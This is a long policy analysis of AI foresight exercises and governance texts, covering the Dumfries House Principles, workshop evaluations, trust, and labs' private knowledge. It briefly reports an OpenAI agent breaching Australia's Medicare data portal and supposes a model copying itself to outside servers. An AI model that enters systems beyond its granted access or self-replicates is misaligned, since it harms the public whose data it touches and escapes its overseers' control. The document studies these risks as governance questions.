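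The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private talks between leaders, then ran confidential discussions with people from the companies, government and academia, according to WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). Ditchley published the ten Dumfries House Principles on 4 December, and the king launched them at a Buckingham Palace reception. People from companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon agreed the text, according to Faisal's *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (2026).

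The five-page document begins by describing AI as "an essential engine of human progress". Under the principles that follow, AI should serve people and the environment, and nobody should gain unchecked power through it. It should be safe, honest and transparent by design. Its benefits and burdens, including its use of energy, water and land, should be shared fairly. It should also create good jobs, protect the entry-level roles where young people start, and widen access to education.

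Some clauses are more exact. Freedom Bunker's *'Little Time To Lose'* (2026) reports that the principles require humans to make any decision to kill, convict, or deny someone care or liberty, and that a ceremonial sign-off does not count. The principles also call for red lines on biological weapons, self-replicating AI and attacks on critical systems, to be set by international agreement.

News reports differed on whether the companies had signed. *Re Carlo riunisce le big tech*, from the Italian news agency Adnkronos, used the verb *sottoscrivono*, which can mean either "sign" or "endorse". Freedom Bunker states that no company formally signed, although the BBC reported that the companies had agreed to the principles. Faisal adds that the document has no list of signatories and no means of enforcement. Royal sources told the British news agency PA that the companies had shown voluntary support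 by taking part in the drafting and attending the reception. The companies have therefore allowed others to present them as supporters, which commits them to less than a promise would.

Private drafting hides disagreements that a vote would expose. In Washington, the organiser's summary includes proposals that met resistance. When a group drafts a text together, a participant who dislikes a clause can ask for softer words, and readers see only the final wording. The king said he had heard of robust discussions and some disagreements, but outsiders don't know which clauses caused them. Confidentiality probably also helped participants agree, because a company can concede a point more easily when its investors and the press aren't watching.

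The principles are an agreement about what is wanted, such as rigorous testing before deployment, which most people would want. To commit each party to specific actions, the drafters would have had to specify who runs the tests, which results would stop a launch, and who must be told the results.

### What "prudence at the frontier" leaves open

People have long suspected that a text wins wider support as its wording gets vaguer. A post on the personal blog dw2blog describes the risk that an agreement with near-universal appeal would consist of "vague lowest common denominator principles". Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that one of the ten principles is that prudence at the frontier is common sense. This principle is a good test of the suspicion because leaders of the companies involved have publicly described how they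 think the frontier should be handled.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has repeatedly called for a slowdown in AI development, according to The National. Qazinform's *King Charles calls for international cooperation on AI safety* (2026) reports that Huang told the September meeting that a company should hold back a product that is not safe enough "and keep engineering". But he also argued that safe deployment is each company's responsibility, not a matter for a coordinated pause. Days later, according to Freedom Bunker, he said that if labs could not make their models safe, "we have to shut the labs down". George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with governments, said at the December launch that developers must ensure "safety sets the pace of progress" (IT-Online, 2026). Hassabis wants time and space to get the science right, and praised the principles because the initiative "looks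 beyond regulation".

All of them can call their position prudent. Suppose a lab discovers that its new model sometimes copies itself to outside servers. Huang's approach would have that lab hold the model back and fix it while its competitors carried on, whereas Amodei's might require the competitors to slow down too. The principle does not help anyone choose between these responses. Huang would presumably have objected if the drafters had written that developers will pause together when one of them finds a dangerous capability. The suspicion looks correct in this case, because the wording is loosest where the companies disagree.

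Vagueness cannot be the whole explanation, since the same people accepted the clause on human decisions, which is precise enough to break. A hospital would break it if a clerk approved every refusal of treatment recommended by an AI system and never opened the patients' files. But that duty falls mainly on armies, courts and health services, which use AI but do not build frontier models. The red lines name specific dangers, but governments still have to negotiate the limits. Duties on developers tend to be worded more loosely. Developers and the organisations that deploy AI should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", and lawyers could disagree about what "proportionate" and "foreseeable" mean.

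In the clauses that journalists have reported, agreement seems to depend on both who bears the burden and how vague the wording is. People find it easier to be specific about other people's duties. The Washington participants were also fairly specific about what governments should do.

Even an unsigned text can put some pressure on the companies. If OpenAI released a model after cutting its safety tests short, its own staff could quote Osborne's words about safety setting the pace. This pressure works only when critics can show that a company has broken its word, and it is hard to show that a company has not been prudent enough.

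### Agreement for different reasons

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who heads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, also welcomed the principles. He argued that companies can no longer operate as if they decide what happens, and that governments should listen to what developers are telling them, according to Antena 3's *Giganții AI s-au întâlnit cu Regele Charles și au convenit 10 reguli*, a Romanian report relaying the BBC. He and Hassabis support the document for quite different reasons. Hassabis values it for going beyond regulation, while Russell wants governments to make more of the decisions.

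The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that such agreement can be valuable. In his 1995 article *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, he observed that people who disagree about fundamental values can often still settle a particular question, because each can support the answer for different reasons. Judges with rival philosophies do this when they agree on a verdict. The group can act without first settling which principles are right, so no one has to lose that argument in public.

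People concerned with frontier AI can often support the same policy for different reasons. A researcher who fears human extinction and a campaigner who worries about fraud could both want outsiders to test a model before its release. A union might support better unemployment insurance out of solidarity, and a lab might support it because mass layoffs would turn the public against AI. Neither pair needs to agree about what 2030 will look like. Their agreement may break down later, though, if the policy serves one party's reason but not the other's. If the outside tests were good at detecting help with bioweapons but useless against fraud, the campaigner might lose interest in paying for them.

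Sunstein's defence fits specific measures better than it fits a phrase such as "prudence at the frontier". He was mainly interested in people who agree on a concrete result despite having different theories behind it. Supporters of prudence share a general idea but disagree about what it requires. Sunstein treated this as a separate case, an incompletely specified agreement, which he also considered useful. A constitution can promise equality or free speech without its drafters agreeing on what those words require in every dispute. But courts usually decide what they mean later, case by case. The Dumfries House Principles have no such body, so each company can go on applying its own definition of prudence until a government imposes one.

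### Whose future the vision describes

A precise text with many supporters can still exclude some possible futures. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies the relationship between science and politics, uses the term "sociotechnical imaginaries" for visions of desirable futures that a group shares, institutions stabilize, and people act out in public. A widely accepted vision can make some policies look reasonable and others eccentric before anyone votes on them. Critics use the idea to argue that a supposedly shared vision often reflects the outlook of whoever had the power to spread it.

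In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) apply the concept to AI risk. They compare a text by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that AI could wipe out humanity, with a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants technology to develop as fast as possible, and a statement from the Distributed AI Research Institute, which defends the right of communities to refuse harmful systems. They argue that such visions can narrow the policies governments consider, often by making AI's course look predetermined. They also cite Bareis and Katzenbach, who had found that policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable. Oldenburg and Papyshev read only one text for each outlook, and their method can show how each text presents the future but not whether any government changed a law as a result.

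The exercises of 2025 and 2026 do have assumptions of this kind built in. Someone who thinks society should refuse some AI systems altogether might accept most of the Dumfries House Principles but would find it hard to agree that AI is an essential engine of progress. In both Washington scenarios, AI kept improving until 2030. Neither had governments halting or sharply restricting its development, so participants had no reason to work back from that outcome to the steps that would lead to it. Guests at Ashby in 2025 debated how the United States should lead in AI, and Fathom records no serious support for the view that it shouldn't try.

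That doesn't mean the developers got what they wanted. The proposals that did well in Washington included higher taxes on AI wealth and more collective bargaining, which few companies would have chosen as top priorities. One of the Dumfries House Principles is that "technical power confers no right to govern". The companies may have accepted that sentence because it requires nothing of them, or because some of their people believe it. No text could disprove a critic's theory if clauses that suit the companies count as proof of corporate influence and clauses that oppose their interests count as proof of corporate cunning.

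Comparing the drafts would be a fairer test. If clauses unwelcome to developers weakened between the first draft and the last, while clauses about other people's duties stayed firm, the critics would have good evidence. Ditchley could allow this comparison without naming anyone by publishing an early draft alongside the final text.

### Agreement without a workshop

In the summer of 2026, the heads of three rival labs reached a more definite agreement than the one on prudence. Over five weeks, Hassabis, Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI each published a plan for regulating frontier AI (Constantin, 2026, *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*). All three wanted independent outsiders to test frontier models before release, and a single body, led by the United States, to set standards, certify companies and restrict access to models it judged too dangerous. They disagreed about how much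 power the government should have. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft.

If no joint exercise preceded these plans, something else must explain their agreement. The three companies build similar systems and face similar risks, and all three plans cite cyberattacks and biological weapons. The companies also share some interests, since a single American standard would be easier to follow than a different law in every state, and a company loses less by submitting to tests if its competitors must submit too. Because the plans came out over several weeks, the companies that published later could also read the earlier plans. As with a Delphi panel, outsiders cannot tell from the agreement alone what caused it.

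Workshops may still have contributed indirectly. Guests at Ashby called for third-party evaluation of frontier models in January 2025, a year and a half before the three plans appeared. Meetings like that can keep people discussing an idea until companies find it convenient to adopt. But third-party evaluation had many other advocates, and nobody has traced how it got into the plans.

The executives, too, agreed on what they want. Each proposed a rule for the whole industry, and a lab can sincerely want such a rule while refusing to follow it alone. Players in Intelligence Rising behaved similarly when they argued for safety and then declined to delay their own systems.

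The July plans also make it harder for convenors to attribute the agreement they find to their workshops, since people who work on the same problem may already agree when they arrive. A convenor with a starter list like Partnership on AI's could check this with little effort by asking participants to vote on the list privately before they arrive and again at the end. It could also put the same questions to a similar group who had read the scenarios but never met.

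## Whether exercises build networks and trust

Participants in a workshop may make new contacts even if nobody changes their mind. Martin and Johnston thought such connections were a main product of national foresight, and Cuhls and colleagues credit participatory foresight with building trust as well. Researchers outside AI have tested both claims to some extent, usually with small groups. They have found more evidence of new contacts than of trust, and few checked whether either lasted.

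### What to measure

Here, a network means who contacts whom after the exercise ends. Exchanging phone numbers counts only if someone later calls. For example, if a health ministry official calls a safety engineer at a lab six months later to ask whether an odd test result matters, a researcher can count that call, date it and ask what it was about.

Trust is willingness to rely on someone whose conduct one cannot fully check. A regulator trusts a lab, for example, when it allows a launch based on the lab's summary of its own tests. This saves both sides months if the summary is honest, but the regulator would have done better to stay suspicious if the lab left out its worst result. Trust is good only when the other party deserves it, so a higher score on a trust questionnaire isn't necessarily an improvement. When teams in Intelligence Rising agreed to slow down, at least one capable team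 usually cheated, and any player who had trusted that team was worse off.

Liking someone is different from trusting them. An official can like a chief scientist and still want to see the data. Officials can also rely on incident reports from a company they dislike because the reports have always been accurate.

### How an exercise might produce them

The simplest explanation for any gain in trust is repeated contact. When a lab employee promises a document by Friday and sends it, the others get a little evidence that the person is reliable, and after ten such promises they have a fair idea of how reliable that person is. If the documents never come, trust falls. A two-hour game leaves little time for this, whereas the OECD's expert group on AI futures has worked together since July 2023.

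A joint task can help when neither side can finish it alone, because each has to find out what the other is able and willing to do. Taking another person's role may work differently. *Co-imagining future scenarios can enhance environmental actors' empathy toward future generations* (Galang, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) draws on psychological research suggesting that people feel more concern for someone after adopting that person's point of view, and that imagining an unfamiliar life can have the same effect.

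Participants may also acquire a common vocabulary. *The impact of foresight on innovation policy-making* (Havas, Schartinger and Weber, 2010) describes people learning when communities with different cultures, vocabularies and timescales meet. In frontier AI, an engineer may use "evaluation" to mean a set of test questions, while an official uses it to mean an audit. If they clear this up in conversation during an exercise, they are less likely to misunderstand each other in an emergency.

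All four explanations are plausible, but evaluators have seldom tried to separate them. A three-day workshop usually includes a bit of each.

### What evaluators of national programmes found

Governments ran foresight programmes for decades but seldom checked what became of the participants. Cassingena Harper (2013), in *Impact of technology foresight*, reviewed thirteen countries' experience for Nesta, a British innovation foundation, and found few formal evaluations, most of them limited in scope. Evaluators had mostly concentrated on the immediate effects of foresight, which are visible by the time a programme ends and, according to Cassingena Harper, include new networks. No evaluation had conclusively shown the effects that were supposed to follow, such as more competitive products.

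The second cycle of Britain's national foresight programme was partly meant to build links between industry and universities. Its sponsors first asked for an evaluation based on indicators, then settled for a softer one because the participants were unpaid volunteers who might object to intrusive questions. The decision was understandable, but it left less evidence of whether the cycle had built those links. Evaluators of frontier AI exercises will face the same difficulty when they want to question a lab's chief scientist who has volunteered two days to take part.

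Havas and colleagues compared evaluations of four programmes, in Hungary, Malta, Sweden and the United Kingdom. An international panel assessed the Hungarian programme in 2004, three years after it ended, partly through a survey that drew 62 responses. Respondents thought its most important effects were a longer-term outlook and more work across disciplines. They rated its success in meeting its original objectives as quite weak.

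Evaluators of Sweden's second foresight programme reported in 2005, a year after it finished, that nearly everyone had enjoyed it and thought they had learned a great deal. They wrote that "personal networks were greatly expanded", and some participants expected this to help their careers. In Britain, evaluators of the third cycle interviewed 28 stakeholders and eight members of the foresight team. They found that the programme had brought together new combinations of experts and officials, and that some networks for joint action had formed. In Malta, the organisers' aims included a core group of planners and new public–private partnerships, and a later analysis concluded that they had met their objectives. Some Maltese panel members also later started their own foresight projects, including one on theatre and one on tourism.

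These reports are encouraging, but most come from people describing their own experience soon after the exercise. Havas and colleagues concede that little is known about whether participants stay in contact once a project ends. They add that whether a network survives seems to depend largely on financial support after the exercise, and cite the British case. The money may have helped maintain useful relationships, or people may have kept meeting because a grant required it. A convenor with no budget for the following year should expect less than the Swedish interviews suggest.

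The evaluations are also less independent of one another than their number suggests, because the field is small and most people in it believe in foresight. Luke Georghiou and Jennifer Cassingena Harper, for example, both sat on the panel that assessed the Hungarian programme and together wrote the study of the Maltese one.

Georghiou and Keenan, in *Evaluation of national foresight activities* (2006), looked at how evaluators had approached programmes in Britain, Germany and Hungary. They recommend judging foresight by its "behavioural additionality", meaning how much it changes what people and organisations do. They also conclude that no single evaluation method suits every programme, and that foresight is only one of several influences on policy. Additionality is also the right standard for networks, though it is hard to meet. Havas and colleagues note that the people who lead foresight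 exercises often already advise ministries. Regular contact between such advisers after an exercise may therefore have begun before it.

### Trust among European and Russian research funders

The most detailed claim about trust comes from an exercise that supported scientific co-operation between the European Union and Russia. Between 2010 and 2014, its organisers wrote four scenarios for the relationship, put them to researchers and policymakers in a Delphi survey, and held workshops where experts chose research topics for joint funding. Topics that only Russians or only Europeans voted for were dropped, so each side had to find out what the other cared about.

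Haegeman, Spiesberger and Könnölä (2017), in *Evaluating foresight in transnational research programming*, report that these workshops created trust among representatives of funding bodies from different countries. All three helped design or run the exercise, so this was a self-evaluation. They used documents, a survey about the later funding call that 122 of 288 people answered, and ten interviews with people who had participated in the exercise but not managed it. The interviews began about ten months after the exercise ended. They report no measure of trust from before the workshops, so their finding is a judgement based on what the interviewees described.

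The funders' later decisions are better evidence, because putting money into a shared fund is a form of reliance and takes more commitment than ticking a box. An earlier joint call for science projects, whose topics the agencies had settled by email, had 18 funding partners from 11 countries and a budget of €7 million. The call that used the workshops' topics had 21 partners from 14 countries and €13.5 million. One Russian ministry joined because it liked how openly the topics had been chosen. But the European Commission co-funded the later call, which may also have attracted partners, and the ministry's reason suggests confidence in a procedure more than in particular people. For AI, that may be the more useful finding, because procedures can outlast the staff who attended a workshop.

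Haegeman and colleagues also compared the names of people who answered the Delphi survey with those of people who led funding applications. They found that 65 respondents later led teams that applied, out of 1,090 applicant teams. They take this as a sign that the survey informed and mobilised researchers. However, the survey had gone mostly to researchers already active in international co-operation, who were likely to apply anyway.

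### Studies that measured people before and after

Rayle and Zegras came closer to measuring networks directly in their study of scenario workshops for transport and urban planners in Portugal, where neighbouring authorities often plan separately. Rayle's (2010) thesis on the project, *Telling the Future Together*, describes two surveys. The first, conducted before the workshops, covered how many people participants knew in other organisations and how often they emailed, phoned or met them. The second covered new acquaintances they had made through the workshops. In *Testing the rhetoric*, Rayle and Zegras (2011) conclude that the process probably made participants modestly more inclined to collaborate, mainly by strengthening networks between agencies. The effects on participants' views and understanding were inconclusive.

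The effect is small but believable, partly because the researchers also reported how little else had changed. The planners seem to have got to know each other without coming to see their cities' problems in the same way. However, meeting someone new is a weaker outcome than calling them later, and the study had no comparison group.

Totin, Butler and colleagues (2017), in *Can scenario planning catalyse transformational change?*, interviewed 26 people twelve months after a workshop on farming and climate change in Koutiala, a district of Mali. The participants described gains in learning and networking. A few had changed their own behaviour, but the researchers found no effect on policy. They concluded that a single scenario exercise is unlikely to be enough and should form part of a longer process, which fits the idea that repeated contact matters. The interviews relied on participants'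 memories of their relationships a year earlier, and a district of farmers and local officials is a very different setting from a meeting of labs and regulators.

Galang and colleagues measured empathy, which people often confuse with trust. Eighteen people who help manage the Bay of Fundy coast in Nova Scotia, including officials, researchers and farmers, spent two days imagining its future in 2072. Before the workshop, just after it and three months later, they rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they felt six emotions, such as compassion and tenderness, toward each of three groups (future people, people alive today, and animals and plants). Empathy for future people and for other species rose sharply, and the increase for future people lasted at least three months. Empathy for people alive today did not change significantly. A second workshop, in Quebec, produced nine complete pairs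 of before-and-after answers and showed an increase only for future people.

With samples this small, the researchers could easily have missed a modest change. Also, "present people" in the questionnaire meant everyone who depends on the coast, rather than the other participants. Even so, the result should worry a convenor who assumes that imagining the future together will bring participants closer, because they may come to care more about their grandchildren without feeling any differently about a regulator taking part in the exercise.

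The same team has collected more relevant data. Bennett Lab's project page, *Social outcomes of participatory scenario planning for Canadian social-ecological landscapes*, lists "rational trust" among the outcomes the team measured before, after and three months after the scenario planning, but gives no result.

Chermack, Coons and colleagues (2015), in *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Perceptions*, added a comparison group. They surveyed people in four organisations that did scenario planning and in four similar ones that did not, at the start and end of a three-month period. Some perceptions changed significantly in the organisations that did scenario planning but not in the others. The survey covered how creative people found their workplace and did not measure trust, but the study does show that researchers can survey people who did not take part in an exercise.

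### Why the cause is hard to establish

People who have given up two days for a workshop have a reason to believe the time was well spent. They may also like the organisers or hope for another invitation. Most will say they made valuable contacts if asked. Someone who got on well with a lab's policy director at lunch may sincerely expect to stay in touch but never do so. Funding agencies have an additional reason to speak well of an exercise if they want the programme behind it to continue.

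People who accept an invitation to discuss AI with strangers are also probably good at meeting strangers, so they might have made many of their new contacts without the workshop. Suppose forty people attend and, over the next year, make an average of five new contacts each in other sectors. If similar people who were invited but could not come made an average of four, the workshop may have added only forty of the participants' two hundred new contacts. The average among those who could not come could be quite high, because AI policy has grown quickly since 2023, with many more meetings and jobs.

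Losing participants before follow-up can also distort the results. In Quebec, Galang and colleagues invited 21 people and had seven usable pairs of answers for the three-month comparison. If people who found a workshop useless are less likely to answer later questionnaires, its effects will appear to last longer than they did.

### What AI convenors have recorded

There is less evidence on frontier AI. RAND has reported what its players asked for, Partnership on AI has reported which proposals its participants favoured, and Fathom has reported where it thinks its guests agreed. None appears to have published data on who contacted whom afterwards or on trust before and after the event. Players of Intelligence Rising may come to understand a rival's motives, but this could reduce their trust in that rival as easily as increase it.

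An exercise can only introduce people who were invited to it. The published player and client lists for Robot Insurgency and Intelligence Rising contain no sign that officials and company staff played together, so these games probably introduced few regulators to the people they regulate.

The mixed meetings had more potential to build ties. Partnership on AI's workshop put people from labs in small groups with trade unionists, whom they may rarely meet otherwise. The Ashby Workshops have brought officials and companies together two years in a row, and the Dumfries House process continued for more than two months after its first meeting. Both offered repeated contact, and the Dumfries House participants also had a text to finish together. If any AI exercises have built lasting ties, these are reasonable places to look. It would help to know how many people came back, and whether the same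 individuals did the drafting or companies sent whoever was free.

### Conduct in a real incident

What people do when something goes wrong is a better test of trust than any questionnaire. A developer that discovers a dangerous fault must decide whether to tell a government before it is required to, knowing that this may bring bad publicity or an investigation. The official who gets the call must decide whether to act before seeing proof, and whether to keep the matter quiet while the company fixes the fault. Both take a risk by relying on someone they cannot fully check. Investigators can later establish when the company found the fault, whom it called first and how long that took.

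In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

The Australian government went between two and four months, depending on the exact dates, without knowing that an AI system had got into a portal for its citizens' health data. Officials did not learn of it during that time through whatever contacts they had with OpenAI. This was a serious failure of communication even though little harm followed, because the government could not have known at the time that the harm was small. It had no chance to check its systems or decide whether to warn anyone.

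Contacts and trust would help with only some of the possible causes of such a delay. If staff at a company know about a breach but don't know whom to call in Canberra, a contact from a workshop could save weeks. If they fear that a minister will overreact to a minor fault, having dealt with that minister's advisers before might help. But a good relationship can't speed up a warning if the company hasn't noticed the breach, and it may not be enough if the company's lawyers have advised silence. A legal duty to report within a few days would overcome that advice more reliably than a good relationship would, although it too depends on someone noticing the breach.

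The Medicare case does not test any particular exercise. For that, researchers would need to know whether the OpenAI staff who handled the breach and the Australian officials responsible for the portal had ever taken part in an exercise together. They would also need similar incidents involving people who had not. The public is also more likely to hear about failures than about a developer who called a government within an hour and quietly solved the problem with it, so an exercise that had introduced them would get no credit.

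Convenors could collect some of this evidence by asking former participants each year whether they had given or received an early warning, and whether they already knew the other person. Smaller episodes would be enough, such as a lab telling a regulator that a published test result was wrong. These are probably more common than breaches of health data, and people may be more willing to discuss them.

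### When closeness becomes capture

Some critics would not welcome closer ties even if exercises produced them. Regulators who spend a lot of time with an industry can come to share its view of what is reasonable, a process known as capture, which can happen without bribery. An official who depends on one engineer at a lab for early warnings may hesitate to recommend a fine that would end them. Another may hope to work at the lab one day. Capture is more likely in frontier AI than in most industries because there are few developers and they know a lot that officials don't. On this view, a government is better off learning about a breach late and responding firmly than learning about it at once and doing nothing.

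Officials who never speak to developers, however, still depend on them for information, and get it from their press releases and lobbyists. An official who knows several engineers at rival companies can compare their accounts and is harder to mislead. A workshop that introduces a regulator to three competing labs, a union and an academic critic is therefore much less likely to lead to capture than a private dinner with one company.

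Havas and colleagues describe a similar dilemma about politicians' support for foresight. Close attention from ministers makes it more likely that someone will use the results, but it can compromise the exercise's independence. They therefore want support to be both "strong" and "distant", which they admit is hard to achieve. In Sweden, people saw the programme's final report as party-political, which damaged its credibility.

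The reply holds only if officials can also check what their new contacts tell them, for example by testing models themselves, as RAND recommends. Comparing officials' trust with each company's record may also help to recognise capture. Trust should rise for a lab that reports its mistakes promptly and fall for one that hides them. If officials leave a workshop trusting every lab more, including one that misled them last year, the convenor has probably done harm.

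### A study that a convenor could run

A convenor could test most of this at its next workshop. Suppose it has thirty places and can find sixty suitable people from labs, government and civil society. It could pair people with similar jobs and randomly choose one from each pair to attend. The other thirty would form the comparison group and get priority for a workshop more than a year later. Anyone who must attend, such as a minister, could do so without entering the draw, and the researchers would leave them out of the comparison.

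A month before the workshop, all sixty would receive a list of the others' names and mark whom they had contacted in the past three months, and why. They would do the same a month after the workshop and again after a year. The researchers would count a contact only if both people reported it, which should reduce overreporting. They should also record any money that arrived after the exercise, since funding seems to keep networks going.

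Questions about trust should be specific. Researchers could ask an official whether a warning from a given lab would be enough to start an emergency response before any documents arrived. They could ask a lab employee whether it would be safe to tell a given regulator about a suspected fault that the company had not yet confirmed. To find out whether the trust was deserved, they could record what participants promised one another at the workshop and check a year later whether they had done it.

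Sixty people are too few to detect a small effect. If the number of new contacts per person had a standard deviation of three, a comparison of thirty people with thirty others would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of about two contacts each. Combining six workshops that used the same questions would reduce that detectable difference to a little under one. These figures are somewhat optimistic because contacts are mutual, so participants' counts are not independent. Participants may also introduce their new contacts to people in the comparison group, which would make the workshop look less effective than it was.

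The questionnaire would take perhaps fifteen minutes each time, but participants would have to name their contacts, and some would refuse. A university team could hold the answers and give the convenor only totals, so that no company learned which of its staff had been talking to a regulator. Participants should agree to the follow-up when they accept the invitation, because the convenor may later worry about imposing on volunteers, as the British sponsors did. The convenor should also publish in advance what it would count as failure, such as finding after a year that attendees had no more contacts in other sectors than non-attendees.

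## What developers know that other participants do not

Regulators have to trust the engineers who run tests largely because they can't look up every result themselves. In a foresight exercise, everyone from outside the labs lacks this information, including the convenor who wrote the scenario.

### The private knowledge that matters

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), guided by more than 100 experts, treats information asymmetry as one of four main obstacles to managing AI risk. Developers know what data they trained their models on, what safety problems arose during development and how the models performed in internal tests, and they keep much of this information private.

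Leading developers also have internal systems that are more capable than anything they offer the public. In April, Axios' *We've been warned* (2026) reported that one developer would not release a model because it was so powerful. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why outsiders see so little of such systems. Once a company releases a model, users complain about it, researchers probe it and competitors study it. Outsiders get none of this information about a model that only employees use. Companies often run "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and may let a model change code or start training runs. So an official who knows the public version well could still misjudge the internal one.

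Internal test results are hard to interpret without knowing how the tests were run. If a model fails to design a working cyberattack, it may be unable to, or the testers may have given it the wrong tools. The people who ran the test usually know which is more likely. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to give the state confidential summaries of risk, but Kwon and Casper point out that it does not require the underlying evaluation data or provide for independent verification.

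Training data shapes what a model can do. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering the data kept models from acquiring dangerous knowledge about biological threats. Companies have legitimate reasons to keep their data private, such as security and intellectual property, but secrecy can also hide the use of copyrighted work. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 index in which major developers' average transparency scores were 34 per cent for training data, 31 per cent for how they reduced risks and 15 per cent for the effects of their models once in use.

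Safety problems can stay private even when they affect people outside the company, as the Australian government discovered after the Medicare breach. Plans are harder to determine. Sam Altman has publicly set OpenAI the goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, but outsiders do not know how close the company is or what it would do if a model failed a safety test a month before the deadline. Plans also change, so an accurate answer at a workshop in May may be wrong by July.

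Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, would add how a company uses and governs its internal models. A convenor needs only some of this information for any one exercise. Release dates and prices may matter more than training data for a workshop on jobs, while a game about cyberattacks depends heavily on internal test results.

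### Premises, timing and authority

Whoever writes a scenario has to decide what AI can do when the story begins. A writer outside the labs can only start from today's public models. A lab employee may know that the company's internal model already has a capability that appears next year in the scenario. Correcting the premise could reveal a trade secret or breach an employment contract, so the employee may say nothing, and the group will spend two days preparing for a future threat that already exists. The scenario can also introduce a feared capability too early, if the lab's tests have shown that it is much harder to reach than the writer assumed.

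A developer that helps write the scenario can influence it without saying anything false, because several futures are usually plausible and the developer can argue for the one most convenient to it.

FAI's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), written by a policy analyst and a former OpenAI researcher, argues that democratic deliberation about AI is impossible if the public, and even many experts, have no idea what companies are building. That claim is too strong for visioning, because people can decide how they want society to share the gains from automation without seeing any test results. It is closer to the truth for scenario work, where a group tries to establish what may happen and by when.

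Predd and colleagues report that players' recommendations in RAND's Two Moonshots game depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a decisive advantage to whoever built it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. In a similar exercise with real developers present, a lab's representative would know more about the company's training schedule than anyone else. The group might recommend a public consultation if the representative said "two years" and emergency powers if the representative said "six months". A company has a reason to make its next breakthrough sound close if it wants public money, and distant if it fears regulation.

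Private knowledge also affects whom people believe. Suppose a union official says AI could already do most of the work in a call centre, and a lab scientist replies that it could not. Most of the group will probably side with the scientist, who has seen the unreleased model. But the scientist may know little about call centres, and nobody else can tell which parts of the answer come from testing and which are guesses. If the scientist says the subject is confidential, the discussion usually ends there, even though the others still don't know whether there was anything to hide.

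### FlowGPT in Germany, the Netherlands and France

Shamir and colleagues report on three exercises in which senior government policymakers from Germany, the Netherlands and France faced a crisis built around this kind of dependence. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In each exercise, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members over two turns.

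In the first turn, criminals were using a fictional frontier model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded the company that built it. The players had no trustworthy way to assess the model's risks themselves, so they had to rely on assessments that the developer volunteered and might have slanted in its own favour. Acting against the company would also have meant admitting a failure of government and turning against a strategic asset. The cabinet therefore had its own reasons to believe good news from the developer that it could not check.

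The second turn introduced a rival model with the same capabilities and few safeguards. It was open-weight, meaning anyone could download and run it. The government lost the leverage it had held over FlowGPT, because putting pressure on one company doesn't help when nobody can withdraw the copies that criminals already have. But outsiders can study an open-weight model more easily, so the cabinet's experts could have examined this one, unlike the model in the first turn, which the cabinet could not assess.

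The players also spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, because they had no agreed threshold for one. They were unsure whether to share intelligence about the threat only with close allies or more widely, possibly even with adversaries. By the end, their priorities included independent technical capacity to evaluate AI risks and more structured information-sharing by developers, which governments might require as a condition of public funding and purchasing.

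The designers wrote the lack of an independent assessment into the story, so the exercises do not show how often real governments lack one. They are better evidence of how experienced officials react in that position. The demand for independent testing also suits the AI Security Institute, which does such testing and helped to develop the exercises. The exercises do not independently confirm the International AI Safety Report, because they were based on it and Stephen Clare helped write both. The players treated the state's financial and political stake in the developer as a separate problem, which better testing alone would not remove.

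### Scenarios that the labs keep to themselves

Developers also run their own foresight exercises. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through what would happen after a catastrophe caused by AI. They thought the most likely catastrophe was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. They expected the public and politicians to turn against the industry, and expected Democrats, if they did well in the midterm elections, to try to shut AI down quickly. They also expected such an attempt to face difficulties, partly because so much of the economy now depends on building AI infrastructure.

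According to Curi, this planning is mainly a race to educate members of Congress. The executives believed regulation had no chance of passing at the time, but they wanted to shape the laws politicians would turn to after a first disaster. Many people in the industry told Axios they expected a major incident within six to twelve months.

OpenAI confirmed only that its teams discuss a range of scenarios in "preparedness exercises", and said it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Curi names none of the executives, so the account of their political aims relies on anonymous sources.

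Companies can reasonably plan for a crisis in private, as ministries often do, and a published scenario detailing how to shut down a power grid would be useful to an attacker. But if a convenor invited these companies to a workshop on how to respond to an AI disaster, their staff might already have spent months on the question, while a consumer group would be considering it for the first time. The companies would also know which proposals they intended to offer Congress and which objections they expected. Other participants would lack useful evidence. For example, a hospital deciding whether to buy backup generators would like to know what the labs think will fail first.

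Oil companies are an uncomfortable precedent for AI developers. Bommasani and colleagues describe a 1968 report commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute that linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. Researchers at ExxonMobil later modelled global warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy, while the company publicly described such projections as uncertain. In 1980 the institute published an optimistic booklet on fossil fuels, six months after an expert had warned its private task force that climate change could halt world economic growth.

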